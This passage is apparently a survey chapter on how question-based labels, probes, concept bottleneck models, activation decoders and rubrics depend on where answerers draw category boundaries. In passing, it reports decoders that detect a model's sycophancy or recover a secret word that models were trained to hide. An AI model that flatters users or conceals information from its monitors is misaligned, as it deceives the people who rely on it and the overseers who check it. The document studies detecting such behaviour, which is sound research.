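| "Direct" labels, Llama | 11.5% | 20.2% | 7.5% |
| "Direct" labels, people | 15.3% | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| Agreement with people, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Agreement with people, Llama | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

On the literature questions, the two models' marks were equally accurate, but GPT-4.1-mini's labels agreed with people's much less than Llama's did. The accuracy of the marks alone would therefore give no reason to prefer Llama.

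However, the gap between 0.53 and 0.81 may depend on a single pair. The researchers chose about equal numbers of pairs that GPT-4.1-mini had labelled "direct", "partial" and "none", then weighted them by how common each label is. GPT-4.1-mini labelled 87% of literature pairs "none", so each of the 17 or so sampled pairs with that label stands for about 5% of all pairs. The published label shares and accuracy figures suggest that people called one of those 17 a direct paraphrase. Without that pair, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with people would have been roughly 0.85. The paper gives a confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.54, which is far too narrow for a sample of 50.

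The difference between the models' own labels is much firmer evidence, because those percentages cover all the students' answers, not just the 50 pairs. Llama used "direct" nearly three times as often as GPT-4.1-mini in literature and about twice as often in the other reading area, yet the two models' marks were equally accurate in both. The regression evidently fit both ways of using the labels.

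Overall, the models did worst on the "partial" label. Its F1 score, measured against the majority human label, ranged from about 0.11 to 0.70 across models and areas, while the score for "none" never fell below 0.87. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the category and to how rarely people used it. According to the instructions, a partial paraphrase covers the main parts of a statement but not all of it, and people can reasonably disagree about which parts are the main ones. GPT-4.1-mini was an exception in the literature area, where it did better on "partial" than on "direct".

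The researchers want people to be able to take over any step of the process. For example, a teacher who disagrees with a label can change it and recalculate the mark. This only works well if the teacher and the model use the labels the same way. GPT-4.1-mini rarely uses the label "direct", and a regression fitted to its labels bases the points for "direct" on those few uses. A teacher who uses the label more freely would give the same points to weaker paraphrases, and the new mark could be less accurate than the old one even though the teacher applied the label correctly.

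### Leaky concepts and reasoning shortcuts

Image recognition researchers have studied a related problem for years. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then uses them to predict the species. Like a regression on yes/no answers, it is supposed to base its prediction on properties that a person can check.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates two ways a model can predict correctly without using a concept as people understand it. A model that sorts photographs of celebrities into men and women might wrongly detect a necktie and still use that "necktie" to give the right answer. Or it might use the concept "young" to store the name of a basketball team that appears in the picture, because the name helps to identify men.

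The second failure is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. Let $C$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat C$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the final label. The representation leaks information about the task if

$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In other words, the model's version of "young" reveals more about whether someone is a man than the person's actual youth does.

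Leakage is possible even when every concept prediction is correct. Suppose the model gives "young" a value of 0.9 for young men, 0.8 for young women, 0.2 for older men and 0.1 for older women. Rounding these to 0 or 1 gives the right answer about age every time. But a second stage that uses the exact values could also tell men from women. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to training, which requires each part of the representation to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information.

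Leakage can raise accuracy above the best achievable with the true concepts alone, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses that surplus to measure leakage. The same paper notes that when there is leakage, a person who corrects the concepts may make the final prediction worse. In the example, changing a young woman's value from 0.8 to 1 is correct about her age but removes the hint that she is a woman.

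These problems also affect systems that use a model's judgements instead of experts' labels. Debole and colleagues tested three types of concept bottleneck model that learned their concepts from models trained on images and text. The concept labels could differ considerably from people's, even when experts had written the descriptions. The systems often made correct predictions from poor concepts, and concept quality was not strongly correlated with prediction quality. In *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a small number of human labels improved concept accuracy by 29.95% but classification accuracy by only 3.84%.

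A reasoning shortcut is a set of wrong concepts that still leads to the right answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the task of deciding whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Suppose a model treats every even digit as odd and every odd digit as even. It still answers every question correctly, because the sum is odd only when one digit is odd and the other is even, and swapping the two labels doesn't change that. More examples of sums would not expose the mistake.

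Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues found in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) that shortcuts can occur even when researchers supply the correct rule for combining the concepts, and that common remedies often fail. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) proposes giving the model one labelled image of each digit, which settles which digit is which. One clear example would also reveal a model that had reversed the question about time. But an example like "It was 10:30 at night" doesn't tell the model how to classify "We were younger then", because it doesn't show where the concept ends.

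QA-Emb is less exposed to leakage and shortcuts than a concept bottleneck model that learns its concepts and final predictions together. Its answering models never receive the brain recordings, so only the weights and the choice of questions can be fitted to them, not the answers. RoBERTa's probabilities may carry more information than a yes or no, which might be why they predicted slightly better than its rounded answers. But that extra information could simply be about how clear each case is.

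*Language in a Bottle* (2022) checked its concepts directly by having three people per concept judge whether it applied to the ten images that the model ranked highest for it. This can catch concepts that the model badly misapplies. But the highest-ranked images are likely to be clear cases, so people could approve all ten while disagreeing with the model about many of the rest. The check also can't find images that fit the concept but that the model ranked low.

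### Uses that need only prediction

Some uses do not require a shared reading. If a search engine returns the right documents and nobody looks at its 9,614 questions, it does not matter whether people would answer them the same way. Jia likewise accepts that a language model can usefully predict brain activity without working like a brain.

Espinosa Zarlenga goes further and argues that some leakage is good for concept bottleneck models. Lists of concepts are rarely complete. If a list for classifying animals leaves out scales, for instance, a model restricted to that list will have trouble recognising reptiles. Blocking all other information would make the model less accurate, and its explanations would still be incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes allowing extra information as long as the model also predicts well when a person supplies the correct concepts, and training it to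 do so.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts part of this argument. It holds that extra information about the final label can be useful if researchers control it, but that it is always undesirable for a concept to carry information about other concepts. If the value for "red" also depends on whether something is edible, a person can no longer interpret it as a statement about colour.

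Espinosa Zarlenga's condition improves on judging a model by its accuracy alone, because it tests what happens when a person supplies the values. But it assumes that correct values exist, which is doubtful for borderline cases. It can also miss large disagreements. In the voxel example, someone could fit the regression to B's answers and then replace them with those of a reader who agrees with A. The predictions would be just as accurate, because the two columns have the same weight and the same relation to the voxel. The reader and B would still disagree about half the snippets, but only a comparison of their answers would show it.

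## Using questions to read internal activity

QA-Emb uses answers to questions to describe a text. Researchers can also use a question to find out what a system already encodes, for example whether a language model's activations or a region of the brain carry information about time. Someone still has to answer the question for each text, and the result depends partly on where they draw the line between yes and no.

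### From answers to a probe

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. To find out whether a model encodes mentions of time, a researcher could take these steps:

1. Collect a few thousand texts, some of which mention time.
2. Have an answerer label each text yes or no.
3. Run the texts through the model and record its activations at one layer as a list of numbers $h$.
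4. Using most of the texts, fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot h+b$ is positive for a yes and negative for a no.
5. Report how often the probe matches the labels on the remaining texts.

The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and its constant sets how far along that direction a text must lie to count as a yes. Like the classifiers in CQG-MBQA, the probe never processes the question, and its accuracy measures agreement with the answerer. Since the same answerer labels the training and test texts, an unusual boundary between its yes and no answers doesn't lower the probe's accuracy as long as the activations contain enough information to reproduce that boundary.

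Researchers often avoid doubtful cases when they train probes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that used the activations of Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on a test set of only unambiguous truths and lies. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), an influential study of such probes, also used simple, unambiguous statements. Using such statements makes mistakes easier to interpret, but the measured accuracy applies only to statements that informed people would label the same way.

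### Two cutoffs, one direction

Suppose a model's activations contain a graded quantity $z$, from 0 to 1, for how strongly a text refers to time. "It was 10:30 at night" might have a value of 0.9 and "We were younger then" a value of 0.5. In the simplest case,

$$h=h_0+z\,v,$$

where $h_0$ and $v$ are fixed lists of numbers. Answerer A says yes when $z$ is above 0.4, and answerer B when it is above 0.6. With $w=v/\lVert v\rVert^2$, the value of $w\cdot(h-h_0)$ is exactly $z$. A probe that compares it with 0.4 matches all of A's labels, and one that compares it with 0.6 matches all of B's. The two probes have the same direction and differ only in the constant.

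If $z$ is evenly spread, A and B disagree on 20% of the texts, including "We were younger then". Yet a researcher with either set of labels would report that the model encodes mentions of time with 100% accuracy. Both results support the claim that the graded quantity is present and that a linear probe can read it. Neither shows that the model's own concept of time begins at 0.4 or 0.6, or that it has a boundary at all.

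*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for explanations that we can't distinguish with the available evidence. The two cutoffs belong to one such class. The paper also limits what we can conclude from a successful probe. If a probe on one layer predicts when a model will refuse a request, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.

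In practice, activations are noisy and probes make mistakes near the cutoff. A's probe could score higher than B's because fewer texts lie near 0.4 than near 0.6. That difference would come from the choice of texts, so it would not show that the model uses A's concept.

If the model's activations instead recorded only whether $z$ was above 0.6, B's probe would still be perfect, but A's could match at most 80% of its labels, because nothing would separate the texts between 0.4 and 0.6 from those below 0.4. Probes trained with several cutoffs can therefore help to distinguish a graded quantity from a stored boundary, which answers from a single cutoff can't do.

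*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) looks for a single direction in Llama-2-7B that represents birth year, a graded quantity. To test a direction, the researchers take a prompt about someone born in the 1920s and replace the activations' value along that direction with the value from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction, the decade it predicts should move towards the 1980s. The paper reports that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights favour directions that fail this kind of test.

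Suppose the question is "Was this person born recently?" One answerer might use a cutoff of 1960 and another 1980, and the same direction would give both an accurate probe. Swapping the values could confirm that the model uses the direction, but it wouldn't establish what "recently" means.

Brain recordings have the same problem. If a voxel's activity rises in proportion to $z$, and $z$ is evenly spread, A's and B's answers both correlate with that activity at 0.85, so their brain maps would look the same.

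Finding the parts of a representation that matter isn't enough to match questions to directions in it. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) predicted brain recordings as well as they could with the original language-model embeddings, using only 1–3% as many dimensions. For one podcast dataset, about 20 dimensions were enough on average. But even a 20-dimensional space contains infinitely many directions, and someone still has to answer a question before it can be matched to one of them.

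### Two meanings, two directions

Two answerers may interpret an ambiguous question differently. One may call a sentence grammatically complex if it has a subordinate clause, and the other if it is hard to follow. If a model encodes these properties separately, probes trained on the two sets of labels should have different directions. Comparing the probes can therefore help explain why the answerers disagree. Similar directions with different constant terms suggest that the answerers use different cutoffs, while clearly different directions suggest that they have different meanings in mind.

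This only works if the texts separate the two properties. If every hard sentence in the collection had a subordinate clause and no easy one did, both answerers would give the same labels and get the same probe. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about sentiment and topic, which researchers can't tell apart if they always change together. A probe may also find neither meaning. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that early truth probes failed on negated statements, which suggested that they had found something that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

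Research on the board game Othello provides a real example of a question with two meanings. Researchers trained a network on sequences of moves and then used probes to test whether it kept track of the board. The researchers could label each square by colour (black, white or empty) or from the point of view of the player about to move (mine, theirs or empty). Both labellings describe the same position. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports that a linear probe was 74% accurate with the colour labels but 99% accurate with the player labels.

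The colour of a disc follows from whose it is and whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't combine those two facts in the way needed. We can therefore use accuracy to choose between the two meanings, which we couldn't do for the two cutoffs. Even here, accuracy mainly shows which form of the information is easier to read. A nonlinear probe did considerably better than the linear one on the colours, so the colour information was also present.

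### Relabelling the doubtful cases

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, deliberately changed which statements counted as true. They used 21 open models and statements that were true, false or neither. The last group included "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which is correct only in a cartoon, and "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which uses invented names. The researchers first trained probes with only real truths labelled as true. They then relabelled one type of "neither" statement as true, retrained the probes, and checked how many ordinary truths the new probes rejected.

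Relabelling statements that contain invented names generally caused more instability than relabelling fictional statements. The paper treats this as evidence about how stable the models' beliefs are, but in the probe experiments only the labels changed and the activations stayed the same. A more cautious interpretation is that the labels chosen for doubtful cases can change how a probe classifies clear ones, because one set of weights has to fit all the labels. The study also added such statements to the models' prompts, which does change what the models process.

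*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a statement as neither true nor false when a model's support for the statement and for its negation both fall below explicit thresholds. Raising the thresholds moves more statements into this category, so the classification still depends on a choice, but readers can see what was chosen.

### What the text already gives away

A probe's accuracy also depends on how easily the text alone reveals the label. Garg calls the score that simple features of the input can achieve the floor, and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. He then measures how much of the gap the probe covers:

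$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

In one study, probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy. Garg found that a simple classifier using only short sequences of text from the conversations scored 92–98%. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' high accuracy doesn't establish that the chatbot had formed a picture of the user. In a harder test, truth probes trained on comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the text-based classifier was no better than chance.

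The floor depends on the answerer as well as the texts. If an answerer accepts only clock times as mentions of time, a search for digits and the word "o'clock" could nearly reproduce the labels. Given the same question, an answerer who also accepts "when we were younger" produces labels that are harder to predict from individual words. If the probes for both answerers are 95% accurate, the second probe's accuracy is better evidence that the model encodes something beyond the surface of the text.

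### Decoders bring their own reading

A user can ask a decoder such as an activation oracle a question directly, without labeling anything. But the decoder learned how to answer from earlier labels. *Activation Oracles* turned seven existing classification datasets into yes/no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and trained its decoders on the labels.

Changing the source of the training answers can change the decoder. OpenAI's o1 wrote the original questions and answers for LatentQA. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues replaced these with a new set, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write questions about later parts of a model's reasoning. The resulting decoder gave more specific answers, but it might also apply a word like "uncertain" to different cases than the original decoder did.

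Bauer and colleagues also found a decoder with useful information but a badly placed cutoff. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic (telling the user what they wanted to hear), the decoder was only 50% accurate, largely because it tended to answer no regardless of the question. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" was higher for a randomly chosen sycophantic case than for a randomly chosen other case 83% of the time. The researchers recommend this measure, called the ROC AUC, for yes/no questions because it doesn't depend on a cutoff and varies less with the phrasing.

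In the example with answerers A and B, the AUC would be 1 against either set of labels. AUC is therefore a good test of whether a graded quantity is present, but it does not indicate where yes should begin. Users of the decoder normally get a yes or a no, which depends on a cutoff.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) made the intermediate step easier to inspect. An encoder reduces the activations for each token (a word or part of a word) to 16 active concepts from a list of 32,768. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the question can't influence which concepts it picks. A decoder then uses the active concepts to answer the question. The team trained the decoder on conversations in which the model under study had assumed something about the user, such as their marital status. They kept only conversations where the model's answers to several questions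 were consistent with that assumption.

These labels come from the model's behaviour rather than an outsider's interpretation, which is an advantage. But the filter removes conversations in which the model wavered, and those probably include many borderline cases. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked whether a model was about to produce harmful instructions, they tried three wordings and reported the best one for each method and type of attack. A user who tries only one wording may get worse results.

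The list of concepts can partly support an answer. The researchers asked the decoder whether a model that refused harmful requests was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts. But that description also covered full stops, formal contexts and future events, so the match is weak evidence.

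A second example is more convincing. When a model wrongly answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the decoder's output mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected such mistakes by suppressing neurons related to dates, so there was already evidence that dates affected the model's answers.

### Checking where the answers come from

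A decoder is a language model, so it could answer by working out the original text or by relying on its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities. They first gave a language model the text and the question without any activations. On six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, the same as a decoder trained on LatentQA. With another model, Ministral, the averages were 68% from the text alone and 61% for the decoder. Good results on these questions therefore don't show that a decoder reads anything beyond the text.

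The researchers then taught a model facts about invented people and asked a decoder about them. When the facts matched what a person's name suggested, the decoder identified the country of origin 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they used made-up names and countries.

They also did the reverse, teaching the facts to the decoder but not to the model it was supposed to read. A faithful decoder should have failed, but this one was right 12–45% of the time, depending on the type of fact. Some of these answers could have been lucky guesses, since each type had at most ten options, but only the decoder had learned what those options were. A decoder that falls back on its own knowledge of people probably also falls back on its own understanding of words like "complex".

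More broadly trained decoders do retrieve some information that isn't in the text. On a shuffled dataset of the same kind, activation oracles were about 14% accurate for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. In another test, on models trained to hint at a secret word without using it, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. As a more direct control, Bauer and colleagues feed the decoder activations from identical words in different contexts and check whether its answers change.

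These controls test whether an answer comes from the activations, but they don't test whether the reader would give the same answer. For a fixed question, a probe may be the better choice. Bauer and colleagues found that decoders trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them, and people can at least check a probe's labels.

### Writing new text to test a description

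Generative causal testing, a method from language neuroscience, uses new text to test a description of a brain area. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, began with models that predict each voxel's response from a language model's activations. For each voxel, they found the short phrases with the highest predicted responses and had GPT-4 suggest several summaries of what the phrases had in common, such as food preparation. They then generated examples of each summary and kept the one whose examples had the highest predicted response.

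GPT-4 then wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on a different description. Three people read the stories in a scanner. Of the 51 voxels tested, 41 responded more to the paragraphs based on their descriptions than to the other paragraphs. The average increase was about 0.2 standard deviations, while the estimated maximum for most voxels was between 0.4 and 0.7.

Testing a description on new text can show that it is less specific than it seemed, which a good fit to existing recordings can't. In ordinary stories, place names and directions often occur together, so a voxel that responds to one will seem to respond to both. The team wrote stories that separated them and tested three brain areas known to respond to places. Place names selectively activated one area and, surprisingly, unappetising foods selectively activated another. The description meant for the third area, spatial positioning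 and directions, activated all three.

But the method mostly tests clear cases. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to write paragraphs with several words related to the description, such as examples, and used a language model to check that the paragraphs matched it. They found small areas of the prefrontal cortex that responded to mentions of time, such as "one o'clock". Answerers A and B would both say yes to "one o'clock" and no to a paragraph about cooking, so the result fits both boundaries equally well.

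A paragraph full of phrases like "when we were younger" would test the cases on which they differ. If the brain area responded about half as strongly to it, that would be evidence of a graded response, but it wouldn't show whether such phrases count as mentions of time. The paragraph could also help to separate time from number, because clock times contain numbers and these phrases don't. Nearby areas responded to measurements such as "fifty feet", and Antonello and colleagues suggest that the whole group may be specialised for processing numbers.

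The researchers similarly doubt the description "birthdays" for one voxel, which they think more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. A story about a wedding would help to separate the two descriptions, since a story about a birthday party fits both. To find out where "social gathering" ends, they would need less obvious cases, such as two colleagues who happen to eat lunch at the same table.

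## Definitions, rubrics and worked examples

An asker can settle some doubtful cases in advance by writing down what counts as a yes and what counts as a no. Researchers call these criteria a rubric, or a codebook if the criteria cover a set of categories. Social scientists have long given codebooks to the people they hire to label texts, and many now paste the codebooks into a model's prompt.

### One question, rewritten in stages

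One of QA-Emb's questions is about a physical environment or setting. Suppose an asker starts with a short version, "Does the text describe a physical setting?" *What is a protest anyway?* distinguishes three levels of guidance: the bare word, a dictionary definition meant for any purpose, and a stipulative definition, which researchers write for their own study. The short question offers only the bare words. The asker could turn it into a rubric like this:

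| Addition | Wording | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A physical setting is a place where something in the text happens. The text describes it by giving a feature that someone there could perceive. | Ambiguity: "setting" can also mean a period or a social situation, and "describe" can mean "mention" |
| Scope | Judge only the words shown, even if they begin mid-sentence. | Missing context |
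| Inclusion rule | Count size, light, weather and the position of objects. | Vagueness in cases the asker foresees |
| Exclusion rule | Don't count place names, opinions such as "beautiful", or places that appear only in a comparison. | Vagueness in cases the asker foresees |
| Default | If these rules don't settle the case, answer no. | Cases the asker didn't foresee |
| Examples | Yes: "the kitchen was so narrow we went in sideways". No: "we met in the kitchen". | Different ways of applying the same rule |

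One sentence in QA-Emb's diagram is about walking in a beautiful neighbourhood. The definition doesn't settle the answer for this sentence, because people can reasonably disagree about whether beauty is a feature that someone there could perceive. The exclusion rule makes the answer no. Another asker could just as well have chosen a rule that made it yes, so interpreting the dimension requires knowing which rule this asker chose.

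Answerers may apply the default inconsistently. Suppose a storyteller says of a video game, "the map loaded and we were on a snowy roof". The rules don't mention virtual places, so the default answer is no. But an answerer who thinks snow and a roof are obviously enough will say yes without considering the default. Like the "unsure" option that Hampton, Aina and colleagues gave their students, a default can shift some of the disagreement to which cases are doubtful.

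Both examples are about a kitchen, so only the detail about its width can explain why their answers differ. If the "no" example had been about a phone call, an answerer could have concluded that any mention of a kitchen counts.

Researchers use similar formats in practice. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), for example, gave GPT-5.5 published papers and prompted the model to draft a codebook for each, covering when the label should be yes, when it should be no, and which cases are tricky or borderline.

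Different purposes can lead to very different rubrics for the same word. *What is a protest anyway?* compares four codebooks that define "protest". ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, requires at least three people and excludes labour strikes and hunger strikes. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, includes both kinds of strike and implicitly allows a protest by one person. Neither definition is more accurate. If a codebook didn't say whether strikes count, human coders would probably ask in a pilot round, and the researchers would have to decide. A model gives a plausible answer without flagging the omission, which the paper calls a silent failure.

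### Do models follow the definition?

A definition in the prompt has no effect if the model keeps using the word in its ordinary sense. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested for this problem with codebooks for protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. They rewrote each category as a definition with clarifications of what does and doesn't belong, and included examples where the original codebook had them. The new format raised Mistral-7B's F1 score from 0.51 to 0.65 on the protest reports but made almost no difference on the manifestos.

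They then tested whether two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, applied the written rules. In one test they added a note to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added to the document a sentence supporting elephants. A model passed only if it answered correctly with both additions, with each one alone, and with neither. Both models did poorly. The models also did worse when the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "LABEL_1", or swapped the names between definitions.

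Some individual mistakes show the same reliance on familiar words. Mistral-7B labelled one event a rally, apparently because the first sentence contained the word "rally", although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. It also put support for education funding under welfare, even though the codebook explicitly excludes education from that category.

Fuller rubrics can still help a lot. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters sorted political events into 15 categories. Some of the distinctions are fine. Announcing a hunger strike is a threat, holding one is a protest, and ending one is a concession. The average F1 score was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with the full codebook, which added examples and rules for commonly confused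 categories. When the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, the full codebook raised the score much less, from 0.893 to 0.914. A rubric therefore seems most useful where the ordinary meanings of the words don't already separate the cases.

But when the researchers listed the same categories in reverse order, 21.2% of the answers changed, even with the full codebook. Accuracy was 0.619 before the reversal and 0.625 after it, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the changes. A rubric for one yes/no question has fewer parts to rearrange, but the asker can run a similar check by putting the exclusion rules before the inclusion rules.

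Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, took the three codebooks from Halterman and Keith and gave every definition the name of another category. A model that followed the definitions would use the new names. Mistral-7B used the new names for 11% of the protest reports and the original names for 56%. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, used the new names for 24.5% of a smaller sample and the original names for 57%.

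Training the models on human-labelled texts made them more accurate under the original codebook. It also made them keep the original categories 5 to 29 percentage points more often when the definitions changed. This matters for systems such as CQG-MBQA, which train a classifier on earlier answers. If the asker later narrows a question, the classifier will keep using the old boundary until someone retrains it on newly labelled examples.

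Swapping names, such as telling a model that "protest" now means what "rally" used to mean, is a much harsher test of a definition than narrowing "setting" to exclude place names. The strongest model in these three studies also dates from 2024, so the figures probably exaggerate the difficulty for the models of late 2026.

In the study by He, Brandt and colleagues, the models did much better with neutral names than with swapped ones, with F1 scores of 0.52 and 0.08 when the prompt included the full codebook. The prompts still contained some of the original names, which may have helped with the neutral names and caused confusion with the swapped ones. Still, the result suggests that models make more use of a definition when no familiar word competes with it. An asker could therefore try leaving out the word "setting" and asking, "Does the text give a detail that someone could perceive in a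 place where something happens?"

### Examples can outweigh definitions

Mishra and colleagues also tested what happens when the examples contradict the definitions. For each report of violence in Pakistan, they gave the model the 20 most similar reports that people had already labelled. They then swapped the names "assassination" and "terrorism" in the definitions, in the labels of the examples, or in both. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

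| Definitions | Labels of the examples | Answers the researchers counted as correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 0.81 |
| Original | Swapped | Original | 0.43 |
| Swapped | Original | Swapped | 0.39 |
| Swapped | Swapped | Swapped | 0.79 |

When the examples conflicted with the swapped definitions, the model did poorly as judged by those definitions. It did almost as well as with the original codebook once the examples were changed to match. The swap had a smaller effect on the protest reports and manifestos, though the examples influenced the answers there too. So if an asker revises the definition of a physical setting but keeps the old examples, the model may keep applying the old definition.

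Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in all 12 comparisons, while examples similar to the text being classified usually raised it. Choosing the most similar examples overall generally worked better than taking two from every category, even when that gave the model fewer examples. QA-Emb's longer prompt uses the same five worked answers for every snippet, so they can't be similar to most of the texts. They may still have helped its models, because they mainly show the format of the task.

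Much of the benefit of similar examples came from their labels. The researchers ignored the language model and gave each text the most common label among its nearest examples. This achieved 88–93% of Mistral-7B's improvement on the reports from Pakistan and about 75% on the manifestos. The language model added most when the nearest examples had mixed labels, which is where a written rule would be most useful.

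When a yes/no question is answered this way, the answer depends heavily on labelled texts that the reader never sees. If the labeller counted "we met in the kitchen" as a description, similar snippets will tend to get a yes regardless of the rubric.

### Revising a rule until interpretations agree

An asker can look for cases that produce conflicting answers and rewrite the question, instead of guessing which words will cause trouble. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, automated this for rules about how a chatbot should behave. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models and had five open models judge whether replies from real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the replies.

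The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share $p$ of the interpretations give a yes, the entropy is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy is 0 when all the interpretations agree and 1 when they split evenly. If one of twelve interpretations differs from the other eleven, the entropy is about 0.41.

One remedy left the rules unchanged and told the models how to read them, for example by sticking to the literal words or considering the rule's purpose. For a rule about recognising universal equality, the best of twelve such instructions reduced the entropy from 0.81 to 0.55. No instruction was best for every rule, and some made little difference.

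The other remedy changed the rules' wording. The researchers had one model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule under all twelve instructions, and picked the five rules whose answers varied most. They trained a smaller model to rewrite these rules, rewarding it for reducing disagreement and for changing few characters. The table paraphrases the best revisions that a majority of human reviewers accepted and gives the average entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

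| Original rule | Revised rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and related rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
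| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are large, and they hold for conversations not used in the rewriting. But the same model under the same twelve instructions made the judgements for both the training and the test, so the results don't show that different models, or different people, would agree more about the revised rules.

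The first revision also shows how a small edit can change the question. Suppose a chatbot replies with a cake recipe. Under the original rule, a literal reader could say that the recipe fails to oppose torture, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose could say that the recipe complies. Nearly everyone would say that the recipe complies with the revised rule, which forbids promoting torture instead of requiring opposition to it. But if most conversations have nothing to do with torture, nearly every reply will now get a yes, and a dimension built from the answers would be almost useless. An asker who revises a question should check how often the answer is yes as well as how often answerers agree.

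### Seven models with one codebook

Raters can disagree substantially even when they share a detailed codebook and examples. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers to study how interpretability researchers describe their results. Seven models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3, classified each claim twice on a three-step scale, once for the strength of the evidence that the method could provide and once for the strength of the claim itself.

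The steps were association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. The codebook listed methods and typical wordings for each step. A linear probe, for example, provides evidence of association, and "mediates" is a claim about an intervention. The codebook also had rules for awkward cases, such as giving a hedged claim like "may encode" the same classification as the claim without the hedge. Every model also received worked examples from five papers, with the reasons for each decision.

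Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the strength of the claim. The researchers had set a target of 0.6. All seven models agreed on the method for 70% of the claims, but on the claim's strength for only 34%. The difference between the alphas is somewhat uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap, but it is plausible. Identifying a method often only requires finding its name in a list, while judging a claim's strength requires deciding whether a phrase like "the circuit" is a technical term or a claim that no other circuit exists.

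The disagreements affected the study's main result, the share of claims worded more strongly than their evidence allows. That share was 34% under DeepSeek V3's classifications and 66% under Mistral Large's. With Claude Opus 4.5, it was 53.5% in an interactive session with human oversight and 41.9% when a program sent the model a fixed prompt for each claim. A shared codebook therefore didn't produce a stable figure even for one model. No model classified the claims without the codebook, so we can't tell how much it improved agreement.

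The paper also uses the key word "encodes" in two ways. In the codebook, it indicates the strongest type of claim, but in a checklist for other researchers, "X encodes Y" needs only evidence of association. Someone who knew only the checklist would misunderstand what the models had recorded.

### What a rubric leaves open

The words of a rubric can also be vague or have open texture, like "mainly" in the rubric that Hota and Jokinen gave their annotators. The phrase "a feature that someone there could perceive", in the rubric for physical settings, has a similar problem. A person in a crowded room can perceive that it is crowded, but it is unclear whether the crowd is a feature of the place. The asker can add a rule about crowds, but that rule will have doubtful cases too.

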